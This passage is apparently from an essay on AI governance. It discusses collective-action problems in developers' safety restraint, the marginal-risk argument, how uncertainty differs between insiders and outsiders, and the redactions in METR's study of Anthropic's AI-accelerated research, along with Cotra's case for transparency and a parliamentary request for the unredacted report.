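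The arithmetic is right, but it can lead to a bad outcome when every developer follows it. If three developers have equally dangerous models and each can protect its own for 12, together they could spend 36 to prevent 40 units of harm. Any one of them acting alone would spend 12 and prevent nothing, because attackers would use the other models. Each can correctly conclude that its own restraint is pointless, so none of them acts and the harm happens.

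This is a reason for developers to seek shared rules, and some of their leaders have asked for them. In a joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

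The marginal-risk argument also assumes that the rival's model is a substitute. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that they couldn't find anywhere else. If that was right, the argument did little to justify dropping the filters at launch. The argument is weakest for the developer with the most capable model, and it becomes stronger as competitors catch up.

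A rival's release can undo the benefit of one developer's restraint, but not what people learned from that developer's tests. Evidence that one model can do something dangerous gives other companies a reason to test similar models for the same ability, provided they get to see the evidence.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Developers know more about their models than regulators or the public do, so outsiders can be less certain than the company about what a model can do. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how large this difference can be. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

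Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks this is a valid reading of the public data but that the results for internal models rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In this case outsiders were more uncertain than insiders and had more reason to think the risk was low. A rule of worrying more when you know less might have moved outsiders towards the right answer, but only by luck.

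Better access did not remove the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, the interval around METR's benchmark estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The company therefore shared some of the public's uncertainty, which publishing every document would not have resolved.

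Doubt that a developer could settle by sharing information it already has should be treated differently from doubt that insiders have too. Counting the first kind against the developer encourages it to share. Counting the second kind against it can only encourage more research, and achieves nothing if no research would help in time.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so companies and outside investigators first need to produce more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, which is hard to do through private channels for legal and social reasons. It would also bring in scientists who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress than company employees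 do. And it would let readers judge the evaluators, so a company couldn't easily get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra's employer, METR, might benefit from a bigger role for outside evaluators, but her argument applies just as much to evidence that companies publish themselves. The main difficulty with her argument is that publishing some evidence could do harm. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But a company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't check which motive explains a given redaction.

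Anthropic has chosen to give evaluators more access instead of publishing everything. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Closing it would help METR, but everyone else would still have to trust METR's judgement.

That trust depends partly on the terms of access. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its misalignment claims, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. If a company could veto a review secretly, readers could not tell whether a missing review had found a bad result or had never been done. They therefore could not draw the sceptical conclusion that Grossman and Milgrom's result requires.

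A British parliamentary committee has tried to get the evidence behind METR's study. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason to withhold the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let the committee examine METR's reasoning without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors, but the outside scientists whom Cotra wants to involve would still see only the redacted version.
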